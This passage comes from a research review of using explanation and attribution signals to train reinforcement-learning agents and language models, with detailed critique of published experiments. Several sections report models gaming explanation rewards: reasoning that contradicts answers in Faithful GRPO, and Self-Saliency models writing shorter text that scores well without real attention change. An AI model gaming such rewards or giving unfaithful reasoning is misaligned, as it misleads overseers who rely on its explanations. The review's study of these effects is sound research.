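Whether an explanation signal has a lasting effect after its coefficient decays depends on whether policies are tied. Suppose λ2 falls steadily from 0.3 to 0 over 200 updates in the choice between A and B. It passes 0.2 after about 67 updates, and from then on the objective favours A again, so the preference for the more explainable action doesn't last. With an alignment loss and tied policies, the effect can persist. If the loss has moved the two-feature policy to (3.2, 0.8) before its coefficient reaches 0, further training on reward raises both weights equally. At (3.7, 1.3), x1 still has 74% of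 the attribution.

*Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) compares schedules for the weight of a related term, which pulls a language model towards a teacher model during reinforcement learning. A constant weight of 0.002 did well at first, but reward stopped improving early. Starting at 0.02 suppressed reward from the start, even though the weight reached zero at step 200. The best schedule started at 0.002 and also reached zero at step 200, leaving time to train on reward alone. It did better than one that reached zero only at the end of training. An attention loss could limit late improvement in the same way, though the timing may not carry over because teacher guidance isn't an explanation signal.

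A coefficient can also depend on the outcome. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) uses an attention loss to pull a vision-language model's attention towards marked evidence in an image, but only for answers that earned a positive reward. Applying the loss to every answer consistently lowered scores across the benchmarks tested. The paper's explanation is that a wrong answer can link words to the evidence in misleading ways.

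### Constraints with a learned multiplier

A designer who can't say what a unit of confidence is worth may still know the lowest acceptable score. Training can then maximise reward subject to that minimum and adjust the coefficient, now called a multiplier, along the way. After each batch, the code raises the multiplier if the average score is too low and reduces it if the score is high enough:

λ ← λ + η·(τ − c)

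Here c is the batch's average score, τ is the minimum and η is a step size. Suppose τ is 0.5 in the choice between A and B. When λ is below 0.2, the agent chooses A, whose confidence of 0.4 is too low, so λ rises by 0.1η. When λ is above 0.2, the agent chooses B, and λ falls by 0.4η. λ therefore reaches the exchange rate of 0.2 without manual tuning and hovers around it, with the agent choosing A four times as often as B. Average confidence is then exactly 0.5 and average reward is 0.98. However, if the agent always switches completely between actions, the final policy depends on when training stops.

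In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested learned multipliers on written explanations. They trained vision-language models to reason about images before answering, and used other models to judge whether the reasoning led to the answer and described the image correctly. Ordinary training on answers raised accuracy from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 steps, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. Since the pressure against consistency can change during training, a fixed weight that is right at the start may be wrong later.

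Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This division can cancel a coefficient. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and two have consistent reasoning. If the code adds the consistency bonus before normalising, only the bonus varies, and the division turns it into +1 and −1 whether the coefficient is 0.001 or 10. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, when rewards are combined before normalising, changing one multiplier also changes the relative contribution of the task reward and every other constraint. Normalising each signal separately before weighting it, as Kancheti and colleagues do, avoids this.

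| Training method | Accuracy | Reasoning contradicts answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and grounding added to reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Task reward multiplied by these scores | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate normalisation, fixed multipliers | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Separate normalisation, learned multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Fixed multipliers gave more than half of the accuracy gain, and reasoning was slightly more consistent with them than with learned multipliers. Separate normalisation therefore seems to matter more than adapting the weights. The only fixed setting tested had every multiplier at 1, so tuning the fixed weights might close the remaining 0.8-point accuracy gap.

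Learned multipliers also require tuning. Kancheti and colleagues had to choose three minimum scores, a step size of 0.05, starting values and an upper limit of 5. With the minimum for consistency at 0.95, the multiplier can rise much faster than it can fall. A batch in which 74% of the reasoning is consistent raises it by 0.0105, while a perfect batch lowers it by only 0.0025. A constraint also doesn't guarantee that the minimum will be met on new data. The minimum for accurate visual claims was also 0.95, but the average score on the test benchmarks, with a different model as judge, was 0.86.

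Fouladi and Rahmani (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization*, use neither a weight nor a minimum total score. Their method compares the gradient of the task loss with that of an attribution loss. If the two conflict, it combines only the parts that don't, so each update should improve both losses. They prove that training converges to a point where no small change improves both. But many such points may exist, and the designer doesn't control how much accuracy is lost at the one training reaches.

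### Plotting the whole trade-off

Plotting task performance against explanation quality for many coefficients shows whether there is a trade-off and lets readers decide how much of one to give up for the other. In GazeAct, success rose and then fell as the coefficient grew, so testing only λ = 0.001 or only λ = 10 would have led to the opposite conclusion about gaze.

Sweeping the coefficient can still miss useful policies. Suppose a third action, C, has a reward of 0.94 and a confidence score of 0.6. C beats A only when λ2 is above 0.3, but B beats C whenever λ2 is above 0.13, so no coefficient makes C the best choice. Yet C is the best single action for a designer who needs a confidence score of at least 0.5. Finding C requires applying that minimum to every decision, because a minimum on the average score would let the agent mix A and B.

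The main obstacle to measuring a full curve over the coefficient is the number of robot trials it requires. At 100 trials for each of six tasks, GazeAct's four settings, including zero, amount to 2,400 trials. Ten settings with five training runs each would take 30,000. A full curve is much easier to measure on simulated tasks.

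## Have alignment losses improved agents that play games and control machines?

Most researchers who use explanations to train controllers have tested them in simulators, where repeated runs are practical. Policies that rely on different features can earn the same training reward, so the most informative experiments test policies under conditions that differ from those in training. A good experiment also has a control run that differs only in the content of the explanation, but few experiments do both.

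### New backgrounds

In 2022, Bertoin and colleagues tested saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN) on five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk and catching a ball in a cup. The agents see only images, and the background never changes during training. The easier of two tests replaces the background with other images, and the harder one also replaces the ground and shadows. The base agent uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns Q-values and trains a separate policy network to pick actions with high values.

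SGQN adds two losses. A consistency loss compares Q-values for the full image with those for a masked image, which keeps only the 2% or 5% of pixels with the highest attribution. A mask-prediction loss trains the encoder, which turns an image into features, to predict the mask from an image blended with a random photograph. The table gives the average return, out of a maximum of 1,000, over the five tasks, with five training runs for each.

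| | Training background | New background | New background, ground and shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| Consistency loss only | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| Mask prediction only | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| Both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

Both losses helped even on the training background, so part of the improvement at test time reflects better learning in general. But agents trained with these losses also lost less of their return when the scene changed. On the hardest test, the base agent kept 23% of its training return, compared with 46% with the consistency loss, 40% with mask prediction and 80% with both.

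The two losses also helped more together than the sum of their separate effects. On the hardest test, they added 236 and 249 points separately, a total of 485, but 621 when combined. Bertoin and colleagues attribute this to their virtuous circle, in which the consistency loss sharpens the saliency maps (images of each pixel's attribution) used to make the masks.

Mask prediction also trains the encoder on images blended with photographs, which the base agent never sees, so the blending could account for the gain from 126 to 375. Two rival methods help to separate these effects. SODA trains the encoder on the same kind of blended images without a saliency map and scored 430 on the hardest test, so the masks were no better than a generic training target for the encoder alone. SVEA, which trains the Q-values on blended images, scored 468, but combining it with SODA gave only 401. The best evidence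 that the masks matter is that simply combining two losses of this general kind doesn't reproduce the score of 747.

A more direct control, which Bertoin and colleagues don't report, would keep the consistency loss but choose the pixels at random. They argue that the masks are close to random at the start of training, and that the agent can still learn from them because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. If so, an agent might gain a good deal just from training on a few scattered pixels. The methods they compare SGQN with also date from 2020 and 2021, so its lead over them doesn't establish how it would rank against current methods.

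### A robot arm and a threshold

SGQN's results were less consistent with a simulated robot arm, tested in scenes with new colours and textures on the table and background. When the arm had to reach for a red disc, SGQN averaged 24.9 over three test scenes, not far below its training score of 31.8, while the best rival averaged −6.1. When the arm had to insert a peg into a box, SGQN led in two scenes, scoring 111 and 155 against 97 and 74 for the best rivals. In the third scene it scored −72, below both SODA (17) and the base agent (−60).

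Bertoin and colleagues say only that this scene's colours and textures seem particularly difficult. A policy that depends on few pixels may also have little other information to use when a new texture alters those pixels. The consistency loss would then hurt under some changes and help under others, but nobody has tested this explanation on the peg task. The experimenters also did not tune the mask size for the robot tasks, so a different size might have helped.

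Mask size does matter, and Bertoin and colleagues chose it by looking at sample masks. They kept 2% of pixels instead of 5% in the two tasks where the moving objects take up less of the image. Keeping 5% lowered the score on the hardest test from 569 to 457 when the task was balancing a pole on a cart, but barely changed it, from 782 to 789, when the task was catching a ball. All four scores are still higher than the rivals'. But an experimenter who adjusts the mask to fit the visible objects supplies a little of the outside knowledge that a self-made target otherwise lacks.

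### Blurring the irrelevant parts

A human trainer can openly supply outside knowledge. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) describes EXPAND, a method for agents that learn from a game's reward and a trainer's feedback at the same time. The trainer watches recordings of the agent, labels some of its actions good or bad, and draws boxes around the objects that matter.

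EXPAND turns the trainer's verdicts into a loss on the Q-values. If the trainer calls an action good, the loss is the gap between its Q-value and the highest Q-value. If the trainer calls an action bad and it still ranks highest, the loss pushes its Q-value to at least 0.05 below the next best. EXPAND then makes five copies of the screen, each with a different blur outside the boxes, and applies the same verdict to every copy. An invariance loss also penalises differences in Q-values between the original and blurred screens.

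Suppose a Pong agent values moving up at 1.0 and moving down at 0.8, but blurring the scoreboard changes these to 0.7 and 0.9. The average change is 0.2, so with the published weight of 0.1 the invariance loss adds 0.02. If the trainer has labelled moving up as good, the blurred copy adds another 0.2, because the value of moving down is now 0.2 higher than that of moving up. Both penalties disappear once blurring the scoreboard no longer changes the values.

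Guan and colleagues compared this with two methods adapted from supervised learning. Attention-Align adds a built-in attention map to the agent's network and penalises the squared difference between that map and the trainer's boxes. Ex-AGIL trains another network to predict the boxes and uses its predictions to filter the screen image before it reaches the agent. The experiments covered a simple taxi game and four Atari games, with five runs of each method.

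Attention-Align, the matching method, did much worse than EXPAND and failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. Ex-AGIL improved on verdicts alone only in Pong. Guan and colleagues report this comparison as learning curves, without a table of scores, but they give some figures for EXPAND. In Pong and the taxi game, it came close to optimal play with 35% fewer samples than methods that used only the verdicts. In the racing game Enduro, it passed a score of 60 after 80,000 samples, while DQN-TAMER, an earlier verdict-based method, took 120,000. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the boxes gave no clear advantage over verdicts alone.

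### Why did matching lose?

Guan and colleagues suggest that training the network to predict the boxes conflicts with training it to seek reward, and that reinforcement learning may be too unstable to tolerate this. The formulas make the conflict plausible. If the boxes contain everything that matters, an agent can play perfectly with an invariance loss of zero. Attention-Align is stricter because its target is 1 at every pixel inside a box and 0 everywhere else, even when the position of the ball is enough to choose the right move. Perfect play doesn't require such a map, and forcing the network to produce one can interfere with the features it needs.

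However, the comparison doesn't prove that matching must fail. The experimenters took the loss weight of 0.1 from earlier work on classifiers and report no other value. In GazeAct, the robot study with recorded human gaze, raising the weight tenfold removed the entire benefit of an attention loss. Attention-Align also needs an extra attention module, and no reported run includes that module without the loss, so the module itself could have caused some of the failure.

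EXPAND was tested against a better control than most. Guan and colleagues also blurred and randomly cropped the same screens while ignoring the boxes. This didn't help the agents, and in some games it made them worse. The benefit therefore depended on where the blur was applied.

The boxes in these experiments were unusually reliable because programs supplied them. Previously trained agents judged the actions, and hand-written code marked the paddles, cars or monsters. In a small trial with people, three graduate students trained agents on Enduro for up to 30 minutes. They gave an average of 2,026 verdicts when they also supplied boxes, only 16% fewer than the 2,405 they gave without boxes. Software tracked the objects from frame to frame, and the students mostly corrected it. The agents trained with boxes again learned faster, though with only three runs per method.

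### Concept-PPO on six Atari games

Concept-PPO, by Ji and colleagues, again uses matching, with targets from a network trained on annotated game screens. Concept-PPO divides each screen into patches, such as 336 squares of 10 by 10 pixels. One attention layer estimates which patches matter, and another assigns those patches to named concepts such as "ball" or "opponent". The alignment loss compares both layers' outputs with the targets. The table shows the average score over five test episodes after 5 million steps of training.

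| Game | PPO | Concept-PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.6 | 20.2 | −2% |
| Seaquest | 438 | 770 | +76% |
| Space Invaders | 1,040 | 1,232 | +18% |
| Enduro | 218 | 336 | +54% |
| Assault | 2,852 | 3,415 | +20% |
| BattleZone | 17,000 | 28,200 | +66% |

Ji and colleagues report an average improvement of 20% in the last five games, but the five changes in their table average 47%. They attribute the result in Pong to its simple graphics, which leave little for an agent to ignore. A simpler explanation is that the highest possible score in Pong is 21, so neither agent had room to improve.

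The 563-point gain in Assault is uncertain because scores varied so much between episodes that the gain is less than one standard error. The differences in Seaquest, Space Invaders and BattleZone are too large to be explained by variation between episodes. But scores often vary more between training runs than between episodes, and the paper doesn't mention repeating the training.

The gains also cannot be credited to the alignment loss, because the architecture changed with it. The ordinary PPO agent had a convolutional network followed by simple output layers, while Concept-PPO had two attention layers in place of the usual policy network. Attention layers might well improve play by themselves. Ji and colleagues do not report a run of the new network with the weight of the alignment loss set to zero, which would show whether they do, or a run with shuffled annotations, which would test whether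 the content of the targets matters.

There is also a reason to doubt that closer matching would keep improving play. In the published formulas, each concept has a fixed set of action scores. The network adds up these sets, weighting each concept by its average attention across all patches:

score of action i = Σ꜀ γ꜀·β꜀ᵢ

Here γ꜀ is the average attention to concept c, and β꜀ᵢ is that concept's score for action i. Suppose the attention matched the annotations perfectly and the ball filled one of 336 patches. Then γ for the ball would be 1/336 whether the ball was above or below the paddle, so the agent would choose its move with the same probabilities in both cases and could not play Pong. The trained agent scores 20.2, so information about position must reach its decision through differences between its attention and the annotations. If the formulas are complete, the alignment loss penalises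 these differences.

### What 30 people made of the explanations

Ji and colleagues also asked 30 people, recruited online, to compare Concept-PPO's explanations with those of three other methods in Pong, Space Invaders and BattleZone. The participants named the objects they considered important, then watched videos of the explanations and named the objects the agent seemed to focus on. The researchers made a list for each step of the objects that more than half of the participants had named. They calculated the score by dividing the number of objects on both lists by the number on at least one. Concept-PPO scored 1, the maximum, in Pong and Space Invaders and 0.67 in BattleZone.

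The missing third in BattleZone is the crosshair, which 75% of participants considered important but only 20% thought the agent focused on. The annotators had not included it among the concepts that the agent should learn. An agent trained to match annotations repeats their omissions, and people who had only been introduced to the game could see this one.

More than 70% of participants preferred Concept-PPO's explanations in each game, but the question favoured Concept-PPO. Participants were asked which explanation focused on reasonable regions and related them to predefined concepts, and two of the three alternatives only highlight regions, without naming anything. The study measured how well the explanations fit human expectations, not whether they fit the policy's decisions.

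### Masks from a vision-language model

AutoFocus-IL, by Gong and colleagues, trains agents to imitate recorded driving or robot movements, and uses a vision-language model to identify the objects that matter. The model first summarises the task and lists objects that might appear, based on frames from the whole recording. An object detector then finds these objects in every frame. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the model processes the frame again and selects the objects that matter for the expert's action. For example, it should select a pedestrian on the road but not one on the pavement.

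The mask for each frame has a soft spot at the centre of every important object, plus weaker and wider spots where the objects were in the previous four frames. The spots from earlier frames were essential. The table gives driving scores in a simulator on the ten training routes and on ten new ones. Each score is an average over 20 drives.

| Routes | No masks | Masks from the current frame only | Masks with past frames |
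|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 47.8 | 49.8 | 62.4 |
| New | 12.2 | 16.0 | 30.2 |

Masks based on the current frame alone brought little benefit, probably because detectors miss objects. If the detector overlooks a cyclist in one frame, the loss penalises the network for responding to it. A mask with memory still gives the cyclist's position in the previous frame 70% of its original weight. Both columns of masks use the same alignment loss and coefficient, so the quality of the target accounts for nearly the whole gain.

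Gong and colleagues also added a deliberate shortcut by drawing icons at the top of each image to show the driver's previous action, with a red circle for braking and an arrow for steering. Masks made with memory gave scores of 44.7 on familiar routes and 26.8 on new ones, compared with 34.9 and 12.6 for masks made from single frames. AutoFocus-IL also scored higher than six methods that used recorded human gaze. On the images without icons, its lead over the best of them was about 2 points, less than the standard error of its own score, so it is safer to say that the automatic masks matched human gaze than that they beat it.

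On a real robot arm, the policy with masks succeeded in 15 of 20 trials without distracting objects and in 13 of 20 with them. Plain imitation succeeded in 7 of 20 and 1 of 20. Each policy had only ten trials in each of the four settings, so the smallest difference, 7 successes against 5 for lifting a carrot, could easily be chance, but the other three are less likely to be.

The vision-language model judges importance only when the set of visible objects changes, which is a problem for driving. If a pedestrian who was masked while standing on the pavement steps into the road, the set stays the same and the pedestrian stays masked. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The method also needed some manual work, because the general detector couldn't find the robot's gripper and the researchers had to fine-tune another detector for it.

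### SHAP values inside the policy

Attributions can also enter a policy's calculations directly, without a penalty. Li, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe RSA2C, which has no neural network. It keeps a collection of past states and chooses an action by measuring how similar the current state is to each of them. The measure is a kernel, a function that equals 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they differ:

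κ(s, s′) = exp(−½·Σᵢ φᵢ(sᵢ − s′ᵢ)²)

Here φᵢ is the importance of feature i, which the system computes from SHAP values for the predicted return. Suppose two features have importances of 0.9 and 0.1. Two states that differ by 1 in only the first feature have a similarity of 0.64, while two that differ by 1 in only the second have a similarity of 0.95. The policy therefore behaves almost identically in states that differ only in features that matter little for the return. Li and colleagues kept these weights out of the value function that supplies the SHAP values, so that a biased attribution couldn't distort the values used to compute the next one.

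The RSA2C experiments include a version that gives every feature equal weight, as a sham target. On a pendulum described by three features, where scores closer to zero are better, both variants of RSA2C scored about −140, compared with −693 for equal weights and −719 for no weights. The difference is very large, although the runs with equal weights varied widely. The comparison is fair only if the equal weights are a suitable size, because the weights also determine how quickly similarity falls with distance.

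The advantage shrank on harder machines. For a two-legged walker, the better variant scored 279 and equal weights scored 265, a gap of about one and a half standard errors over ten runs. For a four-legged robot with 105 features, every kernel method levelled off between 950 and 980, with or without SHAP values, while SAC reached about 3,764. Li and colleagues conclude that the kernel had become the bottleneck, since information about which features matter is of little use if the policy can't represent good behaviour.

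### Pretraining without reward

In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use masks at an earlier stage, when an agent learns from recorded images and actions before it has a task. The agent learns many skills and learns to predict what it would encounter in future if it used each one. Later it receives a small set of examples with rewards and calculates which skill fits them, without further training.

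The encoder learns to predict the next state from the current image and action, and to identify the action that led from one state to the next. The saliency-guided version also trains the encoder to do both with a masked image that keeps only the pixels with the largest effect on the estimated value. A coefficient β sets the weight of this additional training. On four tasks with a simulated walker, the average return was 341 at β = 0, 373 at 0.2, 439 at 0.5 and 396 at 1.

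At β = 0 the agent still does the unmasked exercises, so the sweep isolates the effect of the masks. An agent with neither kind of exercise scored 345, so on this robot the exercises did not help without masks. Sun and colleagues think the score declines at β = 1 because too much focus on salient regions hides other clues to how the robot moves. They report the best setting's results on the same tasks they used to choose it, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it is.

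The saliency-guided exercises also raised the average from 352 to 485 for a four-legged robot and from 44 to 50 for an arm. For a running robot called Cheetah, the average went from 600 to 602. These four comparisons use one of the benchmark's four datasets, and the method without masks may already have been near its limit there. As with SGQN, no run used random masks.

### Pushing a student away from its teacher

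An explanation target can also be something to avoid. Lagiokapa, Loupas and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Gaming Strategy through Explainability in Tetris*, train one Tetris agent to match the attributions of a teacher and another to differ from them, in the hope of finding new strategies. The loss for the agent that should differ is

L = L_RL + λ/(D + ε)

where L_RL is the ordinary loss, D is the squared distance between the two agents' attributions, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The penalty is large when the attributions are similar and fades as they separate. At a distance of 1 between the attributions, the penalty changes at a rate of 2λ, and at a distance of 0.1 the rate is about 2,000λ. At a distance of exactly zero the rate is zero, so a student that starts as a perfect copy gets no push at all. After the slightest difference, it gets an enormous one.

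The attributions come from LIME's linear models. If the training code treats them as constants, the added term changes the loss's value but not its gradient, so the student learns as it would without the term. The alignment loss works only if the code differentiates through LIME's fit.

Lagiokapa and colleagues report that early trials produced behaviour that the teacher did not show, without a drop in performance, and describe the full results as ongoing. A student whose reasons differ from the teacher's does not necessarily have better ones. In the two-feature example, a good teacher has the attribution (0.8, 0.2), and the farthest attribution from it is (0, 1), where the policy relies entirely on the shortcut. Only the task reward can steer the student away from such a policy, but in that example the reward during training is the same for both policies.

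### Where the gains appear

The clearest gains come when the image changes after training. SGQN beat the best competing method by 8% when only the background was new and by 60% when the ground and shadows were new as well. Masks from a vision-language model improved driving scores by 30% on familiar routes and by 147% on new ones. On the two-legged walker, RSA2C scored 279 and SAC 314 when the sensors were accurate. With the strongest noise, RSA2C scored 273 and SAC 252, though SAC's results then varied widely. The two-feature example shows the same pattern, since the rewards don't differ until x2 flips.

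EXPAND and Concept-PPO had no such test, because their agents played the same games in training and evaluation. Their gains were in learning speed or in performance after a fixed amount of training. Such gains seem to require irrelevant content on the screen and a base agent with room to improve.

The form of the loss also seems to matter, and its effects seem to differ between reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the best-supported gains come from SGQN and EXPAND, which compare the network's outputs on full and altered images. Direct matching failed in EXPAND's comparison, and no one has separated its effect in Concept-PPO from that of a change in architecture. In imitation learning, constraints on attention or internal activity have worked well in AutoFocus-IL and GazeAct. Imitation learning uses fixed recordings with a fixed answer for each frame, so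 a second objective may disturb it less. No experiment has compared the same loss and targets under both kinds of learning.

Target masks or boxes that identify the right objects have helped even when the experimenters planted a shortcut, as in the driving images with icons. The evidence for masks that an agent makes from its own attributions is narrower. In SGQN's training images, the background never changes, so almost nothing in it could predict reward. Shadows are a partial exception because they move with the body. A self-made mask can strengthen a shortcut, as in the two-feature example, but neither SGQN nor the saliency-guided pretraining method has been tested with a planted one.

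## Does rewarding explanations help language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over its vocabulary. The model usually receives a reward only when the answer is complete.

Most experiments in this area use GRPO, the algorithm on which *Faithful GRPO* builds. GRPO normalises each answer's reward against the rewards of other answers to the same question. If a model gets a question right three times out of four, for rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the advantage is 0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for the wrong one. The update then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and the tokens of the wrong answer less likely. It uses the same clipping as PPO and often includes a penalty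 for drifting from the original model.

Adding an explanation score to this reward makes high-scoring texts more common but does not directly correct the network's attention. The score has the most influence when the answers are all right or all wrong.

### Rewarding attention to the right part of an image

Vision-language models often rely more on the wording of a question than on the image. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct this by rewarding a model for using the relevant part of the image.

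Their saliency map adds up the contributions that image patches make directly, through attention, to each output token's score, and drops the negative ones. This needs no extra pass through the network, which already computes the score as a sum that includes these contributions. To account for the written reasoning, the method multiplies the attention weights along each path from the answer through the reasoning to the image. If an answer token gives a reasoning token a weight of 0.5, and that token gives a patch a weight of 0.2, the path has a weight of 0.1. The map therefore leaves out anything that reaches the answer without passing through the reasoning.

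Each of the 8,080 training questions comes with a box around the part of the image that matters. The reward is

R = R_accuracy + R_format + (saliency inside the box)/(saliency in the whole image)

where the first two terms are 0 or 1. On test questions, the share of saliency inside the box was 19.3% for the original 7-billion-parameter model, 25.3% after training without the saliency term and 30.1% with it. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5 points higher with the term than without it.

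A version trained on the saliency term alone, with no check on its answers, scored only 0.6 points below the full method and above the version trained on accuracy and format. Either the saliency term is a very good proxy for correctness, or the model learned little from the accuracy reward in this setup.

Gong and colleagues describe the trained model's reasoning as more faithful, but they tested the fidelity of their maps on a model without this training. Removing the 5% of pixels the map ranked highest cut that model's normalised confidence in its output to 71%, compared with 76% for the next-best explanation method. The trained model's maps might not pass the same test, because training rewarded the model for maps that fit the boxes.

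*Saliency-R1* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes an unrelated model of the same name, which outlines the prominent objects in a picture. Detecting saliency is the model's task, and the reward is for accurate outlines, so the reward is not an explanation signal.

### A matched comparison

In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (October 2026) retrained Saliency-R1 on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, alongside several alternatives. The versions in the table started from the same weights and trained on the same questions. The scores are averages over 25 benchmarks.

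| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning (shared starting point) | 62.7 |
| Accuracy and format only | 63.5 |
| Plus Saliency-R1's term | 63.6 |
| Plus attention to a fixed central rectangle | 63.4 |
| Plus attention to objects named in the question | 63.3 |
| Plus attention to objects named in the model's own reasoning | 64.3 |

Saliency-R1's gain shrank from 1.5 points to 0.1. Part of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks, since the gain was 0.5 points on the eight that appear in both averages. Across the 25 benchmarks, the term raised scores by about 1.5 points on finding small details in large images and lowered them by 1.9 points on visual mathematics. A reward for concentrating on one box might well help a model find a street sign and hinder it with a diagram whose parts all matter, but the error bars are too wide to be sure. The comparison also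 left Saliency-R1's weight at 1, whereas Berger and colleagues tuned their own term's weight to 0.4.

An alternative, Self-Saliency, takes its target from what the model writes. If a reasoning step mentions a red car, a second model finds the car in the image. The score for that step is the first model's average attention inside the car's region divided by its highest attention anywhere in the image. The attention values come from only two of the first model's many attention heads, chosen because their scores correlated best with accuracy.

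The central rectangle is a well-chosen sham target because the models examined give too much attention to the edges of images, while the regions people mark as relevant are mostly near the middle. Any push towards the centre could therefore have helped. The rectangle didn't help, which suggests that the content of the target matters.

Self-Saliency scores 0.8 points higher than training without a saliency term, with a standard error of about 0.5 points if the errors of the two averages are independent. A paired comparison on the same questions would be more precise, but neither method accounts for variation between training runs. When Berger and colleagues changed the formula to divide by the average attention instead of the maximum, the score fell to 63.2, below that of the version with no saliency term.

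A model rewarded for its explanations can be expected to learn to write text that scores well, and this is mostly what happened with Self-Saliency. Training shortened the reasoning from an average of 230 tokens to 150 and led the model to mention larger regions, which are easier to match. The researchers also ran the models from before and after training on identical reasoning, to separate changes in attention from changes in text. The two rewarded heads gave 46.2% of their attention to the mentioned regions both before and after training. Across all heads in the same layer, the share rose only from 61.2% to 62.1%.

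*Attend to Evidence*, which trains attention with a differentiable loss, averaged 62.9 in the same comparison. But it ran in a different software framework, where ordinary training scored slightly below the shared starting point, so this result doesn't show which approach works better.

### Faithful self-explanations

A model can also explain its decision in words. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward such explanations for naming what changed the decision. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must choose between two motives, being helpful and taking credit. If the model chooses helpfulness but switches to taking credit when the word "secretly" appears in the story, a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention that word.

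Let I be 1 if the inserted text changes the decision and M be 1 if the explanation mentions it. The reward is 1 when I = M and 0 otherwise. Cheah and colleagues evaluate a model by the correlation between I and M across a whole dataset with equal numbers of influential and irrelevant insertions. A model that mentions 80% of the influential insertions and 20% of the irrelevant ones has an average reward of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, has an average reward of 0.5 and shows no correlation.

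They inserted either a random word or someone's opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is C. The table shows the correlation before and after training on each kind of insertion, first on new examples from the training datasets and then on two datasets not used in training.

| Insertion | Model | Before | After | Held-out datasets, before | Held-out datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
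| Random word | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The improvement on the training datasets was large. For opinions, it carried over to the held-out datasets well with one model and partly with the other, but for random words it hardly carried over at all. Transfer between kinds of insertion was even weaker. Llama trained on opinions reached 0.18 on random words, up from 0.05, but training on random words barely improved results on opinions. The paper's discussion reverses this, describing transfer from random words to opinions, and its argument that the model learned an abstract rule from random words depends on that reversal.

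Opinions may be easier because a simple rule earns most of the reward. The inserted opinion always favours a wrong answer, and the model's own answer is available to it when it writes the explanation. The model could mention the opinion whenever it matches the answer, without using any information about how it reached that answer, but this shortcut doesn't exist for a random word.

Cheah and colleagues did not measure task accuracy. They rewarded only the explanation, which the model writes after its decision, but the same weights produce both, so training could have made the answers better or worse. They also computed the influence labels only once, with the untrained model. If training changes which insertions sway the model, the reward is based on decisions that the model no longer makes. The paper is inconsistent about whether the evaluation uses the trained model's decisions or the original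 ones, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

They checked explanation length and the amount of copying from the prompt, neither of which was part of the reward. Copying did not increase noticeably, but explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. A shorter explanation is less likely to name something irrelevant, but it also gives a human reviewer less information.

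Supervised training is an alternative, but the results so far conflict. Cheah and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models got better at this but still left the influence out of their explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) instead trained models to reproduce one-word explanations generated with an attribution method (*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*). Faithfulness improved on all three of their classification tasks, with signs of transfer to longer explanations and new tasks. The results may differ because Doi and colleagues' models practised writing explanations, not just detecting influence.

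### Explanations that help people decide

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewards explanations for leading people to the right decision, regardless of the explanations' faithfulness. Participants read a short online post and judged whether a person or an AI wrote it. The explanations give hints such as "Look for informal emotive language", but never a verdict.

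Asking people to judge every explanation during training would take far too long, so the researchers built a simulator of human decisions. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who were right only 51.3% of the time, and trained five small networks to predict the decision from the post and the explanation. If q is the predicted probability of a correct decision, the reward is log q. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.18, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69, so the reward rises most when explanations that mislead people improve.

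The simulator is useful but far from exact. Its log loss on new posts was 0.57 (lower is better), compared with 0.67 for a version without the explanation and 0.69 for guessing. In 64.1% of comparisons between two explanations of the same post, it picked the one that had helped people more.

The final test involved 1,277 new participants and 678 new posts. The percentages are estimates that allow for differences between participants and between posts.

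| What participants saw | All posts | Posts by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 50.2% | 45.4% |
| Post and explanation trained on simulated human decisions | 63.8% | 60.8% |

The best of the other five kinds of explanation, produced by the same method with a language model in place of the human volunteers, reached 55.2%. Explanations trained on people's preferences did worse, so asking people which explanation they like is a poor substitute for measuring what they decide. In a second experiment, people guessing a politician's party from a speech scored 61.7% with the trained explanations and 50.7% without any.

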